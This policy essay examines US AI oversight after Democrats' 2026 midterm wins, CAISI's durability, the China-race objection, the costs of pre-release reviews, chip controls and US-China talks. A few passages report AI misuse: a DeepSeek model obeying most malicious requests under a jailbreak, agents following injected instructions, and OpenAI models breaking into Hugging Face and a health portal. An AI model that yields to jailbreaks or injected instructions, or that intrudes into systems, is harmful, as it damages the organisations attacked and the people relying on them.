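Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the result gives them new power over investigations, spending and the president's nominees. WilmerHale counts 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44 in their favor, with a few races still open.

They can use some of these powers without the president's consent. Representative Khanna's letter about the halt to CAISI's reports only requested documents, but from January a committee chair can subpoena them. The administration could resist by citing classification or executive privilege, and a court fight might last years. WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how changes in CAISI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence. The Senate can also block Trump's nominee to run CISA,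 but it does not confirm CAISI's director.

House Democratic leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. That deadline is shorter than any state's except California's 24 hours for imminent danger. But compliance is voluntary, and a congressional committee is not equipped to assess a technical report at night and call the company's engineers. Hearings may do more good, because they can make executives explain under oath what they knew and when.

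Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 55 Democrats would need five Republicans to join them. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump also keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber. WilmerHale calculates that, if every member voted, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives.

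In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) still expects a strong law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks the defeat will embolden Republicans to defy Trump, and that Trump might sign the law. National Law Review describes gridlock as a real possibility. This more cautious view seems better founded, because Democrats don't agree on what to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards written by NIST and independent audits before release. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants a technical agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development.

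The size of the victory does not show that voters support any of these plans. Hashim himself doubts that AI decided many votes. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* reports that voters passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres, but 21 of them were in Ohio. Money for CAISI may be the easiest gain, because it already has support in both parties. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and few presidents would veto a whole budget over $90 million.

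### What could survive the next president

Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and his own arrangements have a similar basis. Early access for the government rests on an executive order, the Super Intelligence Force on a presidential charter, and the White House accord on company promises. The next president could end federal participation in all three on taking office on 20 January 2029.

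An executive order can still last if the next administration finds it useful, as CAISI's history shows. Congress could offer firmer protection in several ways, though each has drawbacks.

| Arrangement | What a new president could still do | Cost in speed | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Revoke it at once | Almost none | Congress has little say |
| Statute for an office inside a department | Replace its head, cut its staff or change its priorities | Months or years to pass or amend | Small, since a cabinet member answers for it |
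| Fixed term for the director | Dismiss the director anyway, if courts allow it | Small | A poor director is harder to remove |
| Independent commission | Choose a new chair, and perhaps dismiss members | Members must meet, agree and vote | Voters can't easily tell whom to blame |

A statute stops a president from abolishing an office, but not from weakening it. Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office, and Hegseth still halved its staff in 2025. H.R. 9363 would also expire five years after becoming law. If Trump signed it in early 2027, it would cover CAISI through one change of president and lapse in early 2032.

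Fixed terms protect officials less than they seem to. Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, in August 2025, hours after the bureau published weak job figures. She had more than two years left in her four-year term. The courts have also become less willing to protect officials from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being dismissed by the president. In 2025 it let Trump keep fired members of several independent commissions out of office while they sued. A director who only tests AI models would have a stronger legal case against dismissal than one who can ban them, because the 2020 ruling left room to protect lower-ranking officials with limited duties.

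Commissions can also stop working. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump dismissed one member, leaving too few to vote. An AI commission without enough members could not have reviewed Fable in June. Even a working commission would struggle to act as quickly as Lutnick, who blocked Fable in a single day, though it would probably have had to publish its reasons. A commission can also become less independent of the president while it keeps working. Congress designed the FTC to be independent of the White House, but its chairman now helps lead a presidential task force while his agency investigates the same companies.

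Testing models and stopping them probably need different protection. Stopping a model affects customers, allies and the economy, so there is a good argument for leaving that decision to an official who answers to voters through the president. Testing a model is closer to collecting statistics, and a duty to publish may protect that work better than job security for the director. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept issuing monthly figures after McEntarfer's dismissal, and outsiders could check them for signs of interference. Congress could get a similar result for CAISI by changing "may" to "shall" in the publication clause, with an exception for details that would help an attacker.

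## Whether oversight would hand China the lead

Any law that gave officials more power over AI developers would face the objection that it helps China. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that "the risk of not being first is high" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task*, 2026). He argued that falling behind would increase the danger from America's adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with AI's risks. President Trump made the same case to CBS in November, saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

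The argument depends on four claims:

1. Oversight slows American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the harm that oversight prevents.

Clayton and Trump apply the argument about China to different policies. Clayton rejected a pause in development, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). A pause is much more drastic than a month of testing. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump told CBS he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position". He has also said that America leads "by a lot", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). If so, a short review is unlikely to end that lead.

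### How large the lead is

CAISI has published some of the most direct comparisons of American and Chinese models. In September 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and an American model came first on almost all of them. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the American frontier, because it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025.

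CAISI's July 2026 tests also showed two other Chinese models well behind American models at hacking. GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, and Kimi K3 got about 60 percent as far as the best American models in the simulated network attack.

Epoch AI, UK AISI and Stanford University's annual AI Index have published other estimates.

| Source | What it compares | Gap | Does it compare countries? |
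|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on several kinds of task | About 8 months | Yes, through one Chinese model |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | The best Chinese and American models on Epoch's capabilities index | 7 months on average since 2023 | Yes |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Only in hacking |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight and closed models | 4 months | No |
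| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | The top American and Chinese chatbots, by users' votes | 2.7% | Yes, but not in time |

Epoch's four-month figure is the lag of open-weight models, not a direct measure of China's lag. The two are related because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies also publish open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

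Stanford's figure looks tiny partly because the rating scale has an arbitrary zero. The ratings come from users who compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The leading models score around 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points, a lead that should win about 56 percent of votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing any votes, so the percentage means very little. The gap is also small because most users ask questions that several models can answer well, whereas CAISI's hacking tasks are hard enough to separate them.

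The apparent gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the choice of test questions. DeepSeek's own results on public benchmarks made V4 Pro look closer to the newest American models than CAISI's partly private tests did.

These measures suggest that America's lead in mid-2026 was probably between four and eight months. They mostly compare models that people outside the company can use, so they can't show how far ahead either country's unreleased models are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Clayton's argument depends on roughly this being true.

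### What a 30-day review would cost

Suppose the lead is four months, at the low end of the estimates. Thirty days is then a quarter of it. Epoch's figures show the best score on its capabilities index rising by about 14 points a year, so a delay of d days costs

14 × d / 365 points.

A 30-day delay would use up about 1.2 points of a four-month US lead worth 4.7 points, or about a quarter of it. If the lead is eight months, the same delay would use up an eighth.

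These figures assume that the developer does nothing else during the review, which is unlikely. The cost depends on which work has to wait.

| Arrangement | Delay to release | Delay to training | Effect on a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work stops during the review | 30 days | 30 days | Shrinks by a quarter, or 1.2 points |
| Review starts on the same day as 20 days of company testing | 10 days | None | Lead in released models shrinks by 8%, or 0.4 points |
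| Review starts after company testing, and training continues | 30 days | None | Lead in released models shrinks by a quarter, or 1.2 points |
| Training halts for 30 days for each of three models a year | At least 30 days each | 90 days a year | Disappears in about 16 months |

If every model is released 30 days late but training continues, customers stay 30 days behind where they would have been. Halts to training, however, add up, because each one also delays every later model. Clayton's objection is therefore much stronger against repeated pauses than against testing before release.

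A later release would still cost the developer a month of sales that could have helped pay for the next model, and businesses would wait longer for a better tool. But the government would get the model during the review, so the delay would not hold up the NSA's work. The delay could even slow Chinese developers a little, since they can't copy a model by questioning it until they have access to it.

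The delays in 2026 were shorter than 30 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its limited launch, a delay equal to about a tenth of a four-month lead. When OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, the pause set it back by at most 0.5 points, and probably less because other work continued.

An understaffed government office could make the delays much longer. If it had to review three models one after another, the last would wait 90 days, or about three-quarters of the lead.

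Competition with China helped shorten the review in Executive Order 14409 from 90 days to 30, since Trump gave America's lead as his reason for calling off the earlier draft. But China was probably not the only reason. Washington Technology attributes the postponement to industry concerns about overregulation, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* cites reports that an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory. Companies can raise China as an argument against rules they dislike for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much each concern mattered.

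### China's own rules

China regulates generative AI, contrary to Trump's claim to CBS that "China has no guardrails". Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, training data and personal information. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under technical guidance from February 2024, developers should test their models with at least 2,000 questions and make sure the models refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden ones.

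China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated material and, from July 2026, on services that imitate human companions. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, told Global Times (*涉AI，特朗普最新表态*, 2026) that China had built a fairly complete regulatory system, with specific rules for humanlike AI and for agents. Global Times is a state newspaper and has reason to print a favourable account, but the rules do exist.

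China's rules don't serve the same purpose as frontier oversight, though. Much of the required testing concerns political content, discrimination and other harms to users. The 2023 rules also exempt research and development that a company has not offered to the public, so they would not have covered a prototype like the one that helped attack Hugging Face. The national AI safety framework of September 2025 discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

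Trump is therefore closer to the truth if he means that China has no binding check on dangerous abilities before release. The US government has no such check either.

Chinese developers also face limits unrelated to regulation, since they have fewer advanced chips and learn partly from American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. If Chinese progress depends heavily on such copying, slowing American development would also slow Chinese developers. They would still catch up somewhat during a long pause, because they could keep learning from models already on sale.

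### Which loss would be worse

"Whoever wins SI wins," Trump said in November, using his preferred abbreviation for AI. He would be right if the first country with a sufficiently capable system could use it to build better ones so quickly that nobody else ever caught up. Even a month's delay might then decide the outcome. But if rivals keep following within several months, as they have since 2023, a country delayed by a month would lose some sales and perhaps some military advantage, and could recover from both losses.

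An explosive AI race would be a reason for testing as well as for speed. If progress were faster, a delay would set developers back further. If Epoch's index rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, a 30-day halt to all work would set them back 2.3 points. But each new model would also differ more from the last one tested, so skipping the test would be riskier.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead, Frudd reports. CAISI's September 2025 tests support part of this. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model obeyed 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions that an attacker had inserted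 into their tasks.

But attacks have come from American models too. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Better safeguards on American models would therefore make some Chinese attacks harder, but they wouldn't prevent attacks that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

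A lead in hacking ability gives defenders time to prepare. American hospitals and banks might have four to seven months, by UK AISI's estimate, to repair their software before a Chinese company publishes a model as good at hacking as the best American one. Clayton says being first will help the country address the risks, but someone has to test the models and tell defenders what to repair. If the government gave up testing to preserve the lead, it would waste some of the time the lead gives defenders.

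### Protecting the lead

Oversight could also help America stay ahead by making models harder to steal. A thief who copied the parameters of the best American model could immediately eliminate the lead in released models. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in the RAND Corporation report *Securing AI Model Weights*, listed 38 ways to steal a model and judged that no company could yet withstand the most determined attacks by the most capable states. They thought companies would need help from national-security agencies to do so. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit Chinese firms.

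If theft would wipe out a four-month lead, a 30-day delay for a security review would have to reduce the chance of theft by roughly 25 percentage points to be worthwhile, counting only time. Few reviews would achieve that. But inspectors can check a company's locks, network and staff access while training continues, so a much smaller improvement would justify the effort. The usual objection is that oversight creates new copies of secrets for spies to target, which is a good reason for inspectors to work at the company and take few documents away.

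Chip controls are another way to buy time. A rule Commerce issued on 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites Institute for Progress forecasts that, by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

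If controls removed a share s of China's computing power, and that power would otherwise double every T months, they would set China back by

T × log₂(1 / (1 − s)) months.

Closing both routes would remove about 40 percent of China's computing power. If that power doubles every 12 months, the loss would set China back almost nine months, and a loss half as large would set it back about four. Either delay is longer than the 30 days an American developer might lose to a review. Chinese engineers could make up some of the difference with more efficient methods, so the delay in China's AI capabilities would probably be shorter.

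Controls may also encourage China to replace American chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy under licence, because they were trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thinks they are probably many years behind. Beijing could also retaliate. It has extended a pause on its export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment, but it could end the pause.

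The administration's chip policy is also hard to reconcile with its fear of delay. It permits sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Trump has suggested that America could sell China the company's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. There may be commercial and diplomatic reasons for these sales, but they could help Chinese developers more than a month's delay for testing would.

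### The case for pacing development

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposes combining chip controls with oversight. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that withholding chips from China would give developers in democratic countries time to build powerful AI more carefully without losing their lead. Governments could then manage the race among those developers through a common set of laws. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, added three steps, starting with embedded evaluators, followed by coordination among companies on how fast to go, and then cooperation between countries.

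This answers Clayton's objection only if American companies do have a lead. A lead of four to eight months would give them time for some extra testing and a few short pauses, but not for a year's halt. If chip controls failed, even the short pauses would be harder to defend. Anthropic also competes with the companies it wants to slow down, so rivals have reason to examine the terms closely.

American antitrust law makes it legally difficult for companies to coordinate, because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A statute or a government-supervised agreement could deal with this. Sacks replied that AI leaders who want to slow down should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", KUNR reports. Each company can slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August, but it then immediately loses ground to its American rivals, whatever China does.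 A rule covering all American developers would remove that disadvantage.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in the United States in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Beijing's version had almost the same wording but referred to AI where the White House referred to "super intelligence", according to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

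Trump said four days later that he did not want to work with President Xi Jinping on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. But after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

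Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Without a text, it is hard to know which decisions the agreement covers or how closely a person must be involved. An officer could take part by approving a machine's recommendation in three seconds, without thinking about it.

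The two sides confirmed a second session of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN, but whether it took place is unclear. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If both governments tested their own developers' models in similar ways, either would find it harder to argue that testing gave the other an advantage.

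The incident channel needs domestic oversight before it can work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its big AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the intrusion into the Australian health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Washington could not have sent a prompt warning, because OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion.

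### Checking what a rival is doing

The American government can learn a lot about Chinese AI from outside China. CAISI can download and test an open-weight model as soon as a company publishes it. Satellites can photograph data centres, whose size and power supply roughly indicate how many chips they hold. Export licences and smuggling investigations help refine that estimate. Former officials also argue that talks with Beijing give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

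None of this shows whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Spies might discover some secret models, but officials could seldom be sure they had found them all.

The risk of losing the lead to China matters less for testing than for a pause. The United States can test its own developers' models whatever China does, and the most it risks is a later release. In a joint pause, a country that cheated could gain months on the other.

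*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to check such an agreement. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, compare their snapshots with the records, and repeat small parts of the training to check that the records were accurate.

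Sampling makes the inspectors' job manageable. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the declared chips, a random sample of 29 would include at least one chip from that run 95 percent of the time. But the sample can't include undeclared chips. If 7 percent of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, as the Institute for Progress forecast, inspectors would need another way to find them. The scheme would also require new chip software and access to private data centres in both countries, which neither government has agreed to.

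The US government could develop these methods on American developers first. It would need access to their training records to prove to China that the United States was complying with a pause.
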